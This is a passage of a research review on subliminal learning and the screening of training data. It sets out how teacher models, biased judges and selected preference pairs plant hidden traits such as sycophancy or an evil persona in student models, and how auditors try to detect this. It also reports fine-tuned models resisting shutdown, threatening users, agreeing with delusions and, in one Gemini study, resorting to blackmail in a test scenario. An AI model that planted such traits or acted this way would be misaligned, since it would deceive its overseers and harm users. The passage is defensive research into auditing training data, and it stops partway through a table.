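Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from fine-tuning with LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at different LoRA ranks. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and each weakened at ranks above and below its peak. Full fine-tuning passed on no preference, which agrees with Blank and colleagues' results. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the training and masked the signal.

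Both conclusions are hard to reconcile with the theorem, which concerns plain gradient descent and does not mention LoRA. They also conflict with Morgulis and Hewitt's results, in which steered teachers passed on preferences under full fine-tuning and, in separate runs, under plain gradient descent.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) resolved much of this disagreement by varying the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the amount of data as well as the rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout, which was too low for the lowest ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at rank 1 and steadily less as the rank rose. With about 26,000 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with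 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank they tested transferred the preference strongly.

Longer training did not make up for a smaller dataset. At higher ranks, students trained on 10,000 sequences for 40 epochs showed a weaker preference than students trained on 26,000 sequences for two epochs. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many trainable weights can memorise a small dataset. In their account, as the dataset grows, memorising it becomes harder than learning the tendency that produced it, and the simplest way to represent that tendency includes the preference.

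Plain gradient descent also transferred the preference when given enough data. It did so with 100,000 different sequences, but not with 10,000 sequences repeated for the same number of training steps. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia using plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that, in a model that handles both text and images, training on 100,000 sequences typically made the trait answer about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256.

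The evidence contradicts the claim that this trait transfer is a LoRA artifact, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce with small datasets. Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while the model remained coherent, so their results show what can happen more than what a typical developer would see. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened transfer in high-rank LoRA, so a developer who adds one to limit side effects could increase transfer.

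It is unclear whether a steering vector also explains the transfer under full fine-tuning. One test would be to fully fine-tune a student on 500,000 sequences, then undo the shift along the direction it had learned, as Blank and colleagues did with their LoRA students. If most of the preference disappeared, a steering vector would explain the transfer in both kinds of training. Otherwise, full fine-tuning must store the preference in some other way. Feng and colleagues found that the weight changes in such students were not concentrated in a few directions, which hints at a different mechanism but does not establish one.

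Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that a student can show the trait much more often under the system prompt used in training. They used Qwen's default system prompt to train a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The student's LoRA changes had most of their effect at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. An audit after training should therefore use the system prompts from both training and the finished product.

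### Transfer to related traits

A student can also acquire a preference that its teacher did not have. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities as a favourite and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. Training on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of naming "green" more than that of naming "emerald". Across all experiments, another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases.

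Of the 30 traits tested, the teacher's trait gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Similar traits, such as colours of similar hue, also tended to show larger gains. A screen that checks only for a single trait, such as emerald, could miss the main effect, so an auditor should test groups of related traits. This is especially important in short trial runs, because the shifts were broad early in training and became more specific later.

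### Preference labels and judges' scores

A biased model can influence a student without writing any of the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model, then scored each sequence c:

score = log P(c | prompt, "you love cats") − log P(c | prompt, neutral instruction)

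The researchers used the highest-scoring sequence as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was 7.9 points lower. Results for pandas were weaker.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel that carries one bit per pair, which is true of the label once the pair is fixed. But their judge also selected the pair, picking a chosen and a rejected answer from five. It could do this in 20 ways, so each selection can carry about 4.3 bits. A judge that only labelled pairs selected by someone else would have less influence.

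Selection alone can also plant a trait in existing preference data. Feng and colleagues applied a method called logit-linear selection to collections that included Stack Exchange answers. They kept the pairs in which instructing a model to love owls most raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Student models trained on these pairs with DPO developed a preference for owls. An auditor who checked only who wrote the answers would miss this.

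In reinforcement learning, a judge's scores replace the labels. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, with eight attempts per prompt. A judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for their prompt. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, they trained a second model from the same starting weights with a judge that preferred a different animal.

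The researchers tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and found a reliable transfer in 17. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' sampled answers often did not change measurably. When they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

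The judge slightly favoured larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal in its instruction, and in some cases writing such numbers made the student more likely to name that animal. Kim and Choi could partly predict where the trait would transfer by measuring, before training, whether the judge favoured attempts that would push the student towards it. This measurement requires access to both the student and the judge. Kim and Choi also found that judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could influence students' answers in the same way.

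### Consequences for screening

Neither people nor language models can detect a preference for owls by reading a list of numbers, but they may be able to detect one in filtered prose. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on answers to ordinary instructions, the same kind of data as the Reagan and UK sets used to test the injection method. Those answers kept faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify. Such data can also influence unrelated models, probably because some of its meaning survives the filter. The signals that are hardest to detect by reading may therefore be the ones that depend most on the models being related.

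Checking such data with a substitute model can give false reassurance. Blank and colleagues tested whether steering a model towards a trait made a teacher model's numbers easier to predict. It did when they steered the model that had written the numbers, but steering OLMo towards the same traits made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. An auditor who used OLMo to screen data meant for a Qwen model might wrongly conclude that the trait was absent.

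Even a trial run on an earlier version of the target model may miss data that would change the finished model. Tang and colleagues found that one checkpoint of Pythia, saved partway through pretraining, acquired little from any teacher. Yet numbers from teachers based on that checkpoint gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave the checkpoint itself.

A trial on the target model can miss a trait if its training differs from the planned run. Full fine-tuning on a sample of 10,000 sequences would probably show nothing, even if the complete set of 500,000 would pass on a strong preference. Low-rank LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate would be more sensitive, although it could overstate the effect of full fine-tuning. The auditor should measure the probability of the trait as well as sampled answers. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) describes a full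 fine-tuning run in which the model almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, while the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily.

Removing suspicious parts of the data does not reliably prevent a trait from being passed on. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each token contributes to passing on the trait. Most of them correctly identified the most influential tokens, but training on the tokens they ranked lowest sometimes passed on as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

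Records of where the data came from would help more. The auditor can check for unwanted traits in the model that wrote, selected or scored the data if that model and the target model share a base model. This test would not reliably show how much of a trait the data will pass on, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass on very different amounts.

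*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, an online post, states that no method yet reliably predicts which traits a training process will transfer. Blank and colleagues' steering test predicts fairly well whether a given animal will transfer, but the auditor has to name the animal first. Morgulis and Hewitt avoided this requirement by freezing the target model's weights and training a single vector on the numbers. The resulting vector was close in direction to the one they had used to steer the teacher.

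## Recovering a hidden trait from the data before training

Morgulis and Hewitt also put into words the vector they recovered from number lists. But their method assumes that someone steered the teacher by adding one fixed direction across a band of layers, whereas in most experiments on hidden traits the teacher had a written instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which looks for the instruction by searching for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the dataset. The auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular trait beforehand. Given number lists from a teacher that loved cats, SALVE returned a prompt for an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

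### Why the data can identify the instruction

Suppose a teacher with system prompt s* writes an answer y to each prompt x. An auditor can put any other system prompt s into the same model and measure the loss, which is the average of −log P(y | x, s). A lower loss means that s explains the data better. Hu and colleagues show that the expected loss has two parts:

expected loss of s = H + D(s* ‖ s)

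H is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers, which does not depend on s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the answers under s differ from those under s*. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two prompts give every answer the same probability. So, in expectation, no other system prompt fits the data better than the one that produced it. Hu and colleagues call this property "prompt identifiability".

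For example, suppose a teacher model instructed to love owls starts 60% of its lists with an odd number, and the same model without the instruction does so 50% of the time. On that first choice alone, the expected loss is 0.673 with the owl prompt and 0.693 without it. A prompt that produces odd numbers 70% of the time overshoots and has a loss of 0.696. Many prompts might happen to give 60%, but few would also match the teacher on thousands of other choices.

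The proof that no other prompt ties with s* relies on a theorem that a language model almost never gives identical outputs for two different inputs. That theorem treats the model's weights as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. It also doesn't guarantee a minimum gap in fit between s* and the next-best prompt. An auditor would not mind if "You adore cats" fit almost as well as "You love cats", but an unrelated prompt could also come close.

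The result makes three assumptions about the data:

- The teacher samples at temperature 1 from its full distribution, so it picks each token exactly as often as its probabilities imply.
- Nobody filters the answers.
- The auditor has unlimited data.

Hu and colleagues' test data violated all three assumptions. They used 10,000 answers per dataset, discarded badly formatted ones, and sampled from Qwen with default settings that exclude unlikely tokens and penalise repetition. The result therefore gives a reason to try the search but doesn't guarantee that it will work. It also doesn't cover a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning or steering, since there may be no prompt to find.

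### From a soft prompt to a sentence

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, and an optimiser cannot adjust text in small steps. SALVE therefore starts with a soft prompt, 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's embeddings (the vectors into which the model converts the prompt's tokens). Gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt to lower the loss on the dataset, while the model's weights stay frozen.

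Replacing each vector in the soft prompt with the nearest real token mostly gives gibberish. SALVE instead leaves the soft prompt in place and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. Researchers do not fully understand why models can do this. In a simpler case, reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a Gemma model could describe the effect of an invented word trained to make it answer incorrectly. Such descriptions can lose a lot of information. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill trained a separate model to describe soft prompts, and its descriptions kept on average 32% of the original prompts' performance.

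The model also often replies that it is a helpful assistant, or repeats the request. SALVE therefore builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 16 ways to continue each of four partial prompts. SALVE tries all 64 candidates as ordinary system prompts, measures the loss on 256 training examples with each one, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. After up to 12 rounds, it returns the candidate with the lowest loss across all rounds. This works because the loss with only the opening sentences usually predicts the loss with the finished prompt. A run took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

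### How often the search named the animal

Hu and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B teachers to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and ran each method five times on each teacher's number lists. The last column of the table shows how often the original model named the animal as its favourite when given the prompt in question.

| System prompt | Loss | Prompts naming the animal | Answers naming the animal |
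|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Found by OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

LARGO, an earlier method, also asks the model to describe a soft prompt, but it uses each description as the starting point for training a new soft prompt. SALVE's one extra success out of 20 is no evidence that it is better than LARGO. LARGO had trouble with owls, though, naming them in only two of five runs. Its best-fitting prompt for the owl data described a love of cats, so an auditor would have tested for the wrong animal.

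None of the other seven optimisers named the animal in any run. In OPRO, a language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, proposes prompts after seeing some of the data and the scores of earlier attempts. For the cat data it proposed "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which describes only the visible task. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in the original experiments neither prompted classifiers nor examples placed in a model's context reliably revealed the trait. GBDA and GCG, which use gradients to choose tokens, reduced the loss but produced gibberish. GBDA's loss was nearly as low as LARGO's, so a person may learn nothing from a prompt even when it fits the data well.

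The other optimisers did better when the instruction was visible in the data. When Hu and colleagues told a teacher model to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO recovered the instruction in all five runs and GCG recovered it in four.

SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from steering. Its prompt named the animal in 22 of 108 runs. That count is generous, because any prompt containing the animal's name counted as a success, including a request to write a sentence using the words dog, cat, owner, park and play. In another 36 runs, the search included a prompt that named the animal, but another prompt fitted the data better. An instruction may be a poor description of what steering does to a model. An auditor who does not know how a teacher got its trait therefore has reason to try Morgulis and Hewitt's method as well.

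SALVE also depends on the target model to describe its own soft prompt. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) warns that a model with covert intentions may not state a malicious objective. The search could not correct for this, since it can only choose among sentences the model generates.

### A trait in the data and a trait the model learns

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 7B and two Llama 3 models. Ordinary LoRA training on the number lists hardly changed the Llama students, even at the most favourable learning rate. SALVE still reliably identified the animal from the same lists, so the data contained the preference even though training had not brought it out.

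The researchers suspected that LoRA training was a poor way for a student to learn the teacher's system prompt, so they tried two changes that might make it easier. The first was to add 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, during both training and testing, to give the training more places to store an instruction. The second was to train only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors. Both changes gave the Llama students the preference. Training the output matrix, which has the same number of weights, had less effect, so the benefit did not come only from having more weights to train. The results also fit Nief and colleagues' finding that a student's LoRA changes acted mostly at one word of the system prompt.

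Blank and colleagues found that, with some steered teachers, a trait can be in the data and even in the student's activations without appearing in the student's answers. Suppose a developer plans to train Llama 3.1 8B on number lists with ordinary LoRA, and SALVE returns a prompt about loving cats. The prompt correctly describes the data, but it is a false alarm as a forecast because the model would hardly change. If the developer trained the embedding matrix instead, the same warning would be correct. SALVE cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the data and the original model, not the planned training settings. Feng and colleagues found that the strength of transfer depends on those settings, and they conclude that audits of synthetic data should consider how developers will use it.

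SALVE is still useful in such cases because it gives the auditor a trait to test for, and so a way to choose which questions to ask the trained model. A short training run with the planned settings could then show whether the model is picking up a preference for cats.

The prompts and the students agreed more closely when Hu and colleagues diluted Qwen's data with random numbers or with numbers from a teacher without a preference. SALVE began to name the animal at about the dilution where the student's preference began to rise, except for eagles, where students often gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal. This is encouraging for screening mixed datasets, but the filler was also lists of numbers, and a real mixture would contain many kinds of text.

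Earlier results were less promising. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) judged that auditors could not screen for traits tied to a particular word before training, though they could recover them afterwards. SALVE's results with animal names contradict this as a general rule. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found no sign of the animal in a model's activations or gradients on data from prompted teachers. This is compatible with SALVE's success because activations show what the model computes while reading the numbers, whereas SALVE tests which instruction would make the model write them. Methods that average activations over a dataset could therefore miss a trait that SALVE finds.

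### Preference data selected to carry a trait

Logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues used to plant a love of owls by choosing existing preference pairs, can also plant broader traits. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Models they trained on the selected pairs took on a different persona or replied in a language that did not appear in the data. These effects carried over readily to models with different architectures, unlike most effects of number lists.

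Hu and colleagues used this method to select 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. One selection favoured sycophancy and another favoured an evil persona. Training five different models on the selected pairs increased the intended trait more than training on random pairs did.

To screen the pairs, the researchers ran SALVE three times on each of the five original models, using the DPO loss to measure fit. Claude Sonnet 5, as the auditor, read each recovered prompt and made five predictions about how training would change the model. A separate judge checked whether any of the five matched the planted trait, and the researchers repeated this ten times per prompt. The auditor succeeded in 62% of attempts for sycophancy and 74% for misalignment. It named sycophancy in about 3% of attempts and misalignment in none when the prompts were recovered from random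 pairs.

Most of that 3% came from one run in which SALVE returned an empty prompt. The auditor still predicted sycophancy in four of its ten attempts, which shows how easily five guesses can include a common fault without evidence.

The average success rate also hides large differences between runs. For sycophancy, five of the 15 prompts led the auditor to the right answer in at most one of ten attempts. One of these was an instruction to be mean, almost the opposite of the planted trait. Even successful prompts could contain invented details. One from OLMo 3 included a promise to give only compliments, but also the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". Repeating the search helps, since most models produced at least one clear prompt in three runs, but an auditor who did not know the planted trait would have to decide which prompt to believe.

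SALVE's advantage over LARGO depended on the trait. For misalignment, the auditor succeeded 74% of the time with SALVE and at most 42% with LARGO. For sycophancy, LARGO's best setting reached 70%, compared with SALVE's 62%.

### Sycophancy spread through ordinary preference data

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on data that they had constructed to carry a trait. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in Dolci, which nobody had selected to carry one. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions, objected to its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. Preference training on Dolci raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Bhalla and colleagues had seen little change on a broad set of sycophancy tests after training on Dolci. The results may differ because the two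 groups used different tests or models.

The researchers found no examples in Dolci of an assistant giving in to a user who was wrong. Chosen answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels on these pairs, training lowered OLMo's sycophancy rate to 0.6%.

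They then trained OLMo on answers from 15 different pairs of models. The resulting rate of sycophancy rose with

ln(rate of the model writing chosen answers / rate of the model writing rejected answers)

with an R² of 0.76. The relation also held for the full Dolci dataset, where many models wrote the answers. A developer could calculate this ratio before training by testing only the models that wrote the data. It would be 0 for two equally sycophantic models and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. The developer would need to know who wrote each answer and to have thought of testing for sycophancy.

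The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's answers matched the change in the model's activations, but removing the top 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 random pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Logit-linear selection, which worked on Tulu 2.5, also failed to find a subset of the Qwen pairs that made the model much more sycophantic than a random subset did.

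Nobody has reported whether SALVE would detect this kind of sycophancy. Hu and colleagues expect a single prompt to capture only a dataset's most obvious effects. The most obvious difference between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B is probably the quality of their answers, so SALVE might return a request for accurate and detailed answers, which would give an auditor no reason to worry. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing a dataset into parts and recovering a prompt from each, but that may not help if every part carries the same faint preference.

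## A test on thousands of datasets with unexpected side effects

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on a handful of datasets, often ones they had built themselves. Success on four sets of number lists is weak evidence that a method will work on other datasets. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues, from the non-profit Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, made a larger test possible by releasing 6,575 datasets that change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. They named the collection DSSE-1, for "datasets with surprising side effects". By their count, earlier papers had described 90 such datasets.

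Each dataset has about 150 questions with answers, typically on everyday subjects such as cooking, travel and household repairs. One dataset gives advice on yellowing houseplants, stripped screws and packing a carry-on bag. A small model trained on it sometimes got the century wrong, and once gave the year as around 1892.

An automated search for datasets that would cause one of eight behaviours produced 9,119 candidates. Judge models that had not been used in the search then re-scored the candidates to select the final collection. Four of the behaviours concern safety: encouraging self-harm, suggesting driving after drinking, threatening the user, and resisting shutdown. The others are speaking as if from the past, becoming distressed when insulted, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

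### Elicitation, naturalness and surprise

Ye and colleagues define these datasets by three criteria. Elicitation means that training on the data makes the target behaviour more common. To measure it, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset with LoRA and asked the model between 75 and 96 test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave each answer a score J of 1 for a clear case of the behaviour, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.2 for a faint one and 0 for none. The elicitation score is the average over n questions:

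E = (1/n) Σⱼ J(xⱼ, yⱼ)

A dataset passed if E was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model's score and at least three answers scored above zero. These criteria are easy to meet for rare behaviours. The original model never threatened the user, so any three threatening answers were enough. One dataset, with explanations of photosynthesis, Napoleon and the offside rule, was included because the model trained on it made clear threats in three of 96 answers, a score of about 0.03.

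Most of the test questions do not mention the behaviour. For drink-driving, 48 of the 80 questions ask about topics like commutes and nights out, so the model has to bring up drinking and driving unprompted. Most questions in an earlier version asked for permission to drive after drinking, but Ye and colleagues found that any model that had become generally reassuring scored well on that version.

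To measure naturalness, the researchers had a judge model compare two datasets at a time and choose the one that looked more like real data for fine-tuning an assistant. They converted the results into chess-style ratings, in which the judge should prefer a dataset rated 200 points above another about 76% of the time. Single comparisons were unreliable. When the judge saw the same pair in both orders and made a definite choice each time, it reversed its choice 42% of the time. Ratings based on 16 comparisons were much more stable. Many of the datasets rated as highly as real data from Tulu 3, while the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment work rated far lower.

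An effect is surprising if someone who reads the data would not predict it. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read a whole dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours, and the surprise score is the share of the three that chose wrongly. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been wrong for (7/8)³, or about 67%, so at least one of them could usually find some clue in the text.

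A harder version of the test was closer to a real audit because it gave Claude Opus 4.8 no list of behaviours to choose from. The model read the data and named up to four possible effects. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets, partly matched it for 37%, and was at most faintly related to it for the rest.

The final selection had no minimum score for naturalness or surprise, so the 6,575 datasets include some that look odd and some whose effects are easy to predict. Ye and colleagues published the scores so that users could choose their own level of difficulty.

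### Predictions by researchers and by a language model

To compare these scores with human judgement, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most at PhD level. Each read nine datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. One of the nine was an attention check, with rows that openly showed the behaviour. Four people failed it, leaving 21 people with eight predictions each, or 168 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol made three predictions for each of the 64 datasets in the study.

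After the study, the researchers found that many of the datasets caused more than one behaviour. They trained the model twice more on each dataset and accepted the intended behaviour as well as any other that appeared both times. The table also includes the score of a forecaster who always gives the same answer, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Forecaster | Any behaviour the data caused | Intended behaviour only |
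|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The two scorings differ so much because about four of the eight answers were correct for a typical dataset under the lenient one. Of the 64 datasets, 43 caused resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did.

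GPT-5.6 Sol gained most of its additional credit from one answer, "resists shutdown". It made 192 predictions and named the intended behaviour in 110. It answered "resists shutdown" in 64 of the other 82, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. Only 12 other answers earned credit. "Resists shutdown" would have been correct about as often across the study's datasets in general, so its success rate here is little evidence that the model had recognised something in those particular datasets. The human participants' additional credit was spread over seven behaviours.

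The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or standard refusals, and fine-tuning made it more likely to engage with the questions. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is why resisting shutdown was so common. Part of the measured increase may therefore have little to do with self-preservation.

The stricter scoring better measures whether a forecaster can connect a dataset with its intended effect, though it marks some true predictions as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the participants under both the strict and lenient scoring. The participants were only 8 points above chance under the strict scoring and 13 under the lenient, with confidence intervals about 14 points wide.

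The comparison somewhat favored GPT-5.6 Sol, which read every row. Participants saw ten rows at first and opened the rest in only 35% of trials. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a professional auditor with an afternoon might do better.

The model's 57% also depends on how the researchers chose the datasets. For each behaviour, they took eight datasets: two that none of the three GPT-5.6 auditors had identified, two that only one had, two that exactly two had, and two that all three had. This fixed the auditors' average accuracy on the 64 datasets at 50%, whatever it was on the whole collection. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those auditors, so its 57% in new trials does not measure its accuracy on DSSE-1 as a whole.

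Still, people and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. On the lenient scoring, participants were 24 points above chance on datasets that all three auditors had identified, but 5 points above chance on those that none had. They also did worse on the most natural third of the datasets, which a reviewer is most likely to approve, scoring 7 points above chance there compared with 22 on the least natural third.

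Everyone in the study knew that each dataset caused at least one of the eight behaviours. The researchers removed the option "none of the above" from the auditors' test because the models chose it too often. An auditor screening real data has to decide whether the data will cause any such behaviour at all. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance on a question of that kind in AlignmentForecastBench. High accuracy on DSSE-1 would not show how often a screen raises false alarms about harmless data.

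### Whether the effects carry over to other models

The researchers had selected every dataset for its effect on one small model. To test whether the effects transferred to other models, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They counted an effect as transferring if the behaviour rose significantly above the model's starting rate. By this measure, 72% of the datasets affected all five models, and 82% affected the largest one. The share that affected all five ranged from 55% for drink-driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona.

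Most results with number lists, by contrast, depend on the teacher and student being closely related. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals by training them on random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the training loss. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds. The DSSE-1 datasets consist of meaningful text, which different models may interpret in similar ways. If so, an auditor could learn something about how a dataset would affect a large model by testing it on a small one, which takes less compute.

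Such a trial would be least reliable for datasets whose effects auditors fail to predict, which is where it is most needed. Of the datasets whose effects all three auditors predicted, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those whose effects no auditor predicted. Effects that are hard to predict may depend more on quirks of the original Qwen model. They may also be weaker, and so fall below the threshold more often in other models. The transfer results do not distinguish between these explanations.

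The 72% probably includes some effects unrelated to the particular dataset. The transfer test compared each model only with its state before any fine-tuning, and Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was enough to pass the threshold for some behaviours. Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark avoids this problem by subtracting the drift that harmless training causes.

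A later version of the collection, DSSE-1.1, adds a similar safeguard. The researchers trained 40 models on random samples of Tulu 3 and required each dataset's score to exceed those models' average score by three standard deviations. They also rewrote the questions about shutdown and revised the scoring instructions to reduce false positives. The new version contains 6,915 datasets covering 18 behaviours.

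### Effects that disappear on retraining

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data again does not always reproduce the effect. Ye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1. The second time, 66% of the datasets passed the stricter test, and 75% passed the looser comparison with the original model.

How the researchers selected datasets helps explain this. The judge models that re-scored the candidates read the same saved answers from a single training run. This guarded against mistakes by the first judge but not against luck in the training or in the sampling of answers, so a dataset that had passed by chance would usually pass again.

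Weak effects were more likely to disappear, but an auditor could not have used the scores to tell which effects would disappear. The median original score was 0.089 for the datasets that failed and 0.103 for those that passed.

A wrong forecast may therefore reflect an unlucky training run more than a fault in the screening method. A fairer test would train several models on each dataset and compare the forecast probability with the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. This would take several times as much compute, though each run needs little with 150 rows and a small model.

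### Several effects from one dataset

Ye and colleagues also tested the retrained models for all 18 behaviours. Among the datasets that reproduced their intended effect, 96% also caused at least one other behaviour, with an average of four others. Three behaviours appeared in more than half of the models: resisting shutdown, agreeing with a user's delusions, and arguing for faster AI development with less caution. When these three are excluded, 84% of the datasets still had an additional effect.

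The data look less surprising when the additional effects are counted. All three auditors missed the intended behaviour in 44% of the 540 sampled cases, but all three missed every behaviour the data caused in only 28%. Much of the difference came from two additional effects, resisting shutdown and agreeing with delusions.

The collection records each dataset's intended behaviour but has no complete list of its other effects. Suppose researchers selected a set of recipes to make a model flirtatious, and a screen predicts that it will make the model seek power. The prediction could be wrong, or it could be right about an effect that nobody measured. Ye and colleagues therefore advise scoring a method on whether it finds the intended behaviour and treating the dataset's other effects as unknown.

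Predicting the whole set of changes is harder. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a separate contest to predict how training a model towards or away from each of 24 tendencies would change the others. Measurement noise limited the possible rank correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.85. The best entry reached 0.30, with missing predictions counted as zero, which is better than chance but too weak for a developer to rely on.

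### Small effects, small models and synthetic data

Many of the effects are modest. In the largest group of candidates, the average elicitation score was between 0.16 and 0.22 for five behaviours and between 0.01 and 0.04 for the other three, which were encouraging self-harm, threatening the user and speaking as if from the past. Even a low rate of serious behaviour can matter, because a widely used assistant answers many questions.

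Some of the answers also look more like confusion than a new character. A model trained on recipes and homework help told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home", then advised them not to drive for 24 hours. The judge gave this answer the full score of 1. The model that placed itself around 1892 added that the Great Fire of London had happened that year, and in another answer it placed itself in the 1950s. A model with 1.7 billion parameters makes mistakes like these easily. Larger models may be less prone to them, but the largest in the study has at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use.

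All the datasets are synthetic and contain about 150 rows each, and the tests are single questions rather than conversations. Commercial fine-tuning sets are much larger and more varied, so an effect that depends on 150 consistent rows might vanish in a commercial set. Claude Opus 4.7's business-skills training shows that harmful side effects do occur in production, but it is a single case.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini trained on example answers but not yet put through later stages of training. It was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced both behaviours largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with a different teacher's removed the behaviours, but deleting those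 prompts did not. They could not identify which rows or properties of the data still passed on the behaviours after filtering.

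## How far a screen can be trusted

A developer deciding whether to act on a screen's warning needs to know how often such warnings are right. The developer can't read this rate directly from the published accuracy figures, because researchers have tested each method on different datasets and against a different definition of a harmful change. The rate also depends on how the developer plans to train the model and on how common harmful datasets are.

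### The methods compared

In the table, a forecast counts as blind if the researchers fixed it before they could see the outcome.

| Method | Access to the target model | Trait named in advance? | Unit scored | True outcome in the tests | Blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona directions | Activations | Yes | Dataset or row | Behaviour after training on selected rows | Ranking only, no forecast of size |
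| Villain feature from a sparse autoencoder | Activations | Yes, once someone has found the feature | Dataset or row | Whether the advice in the data was wrong | No |
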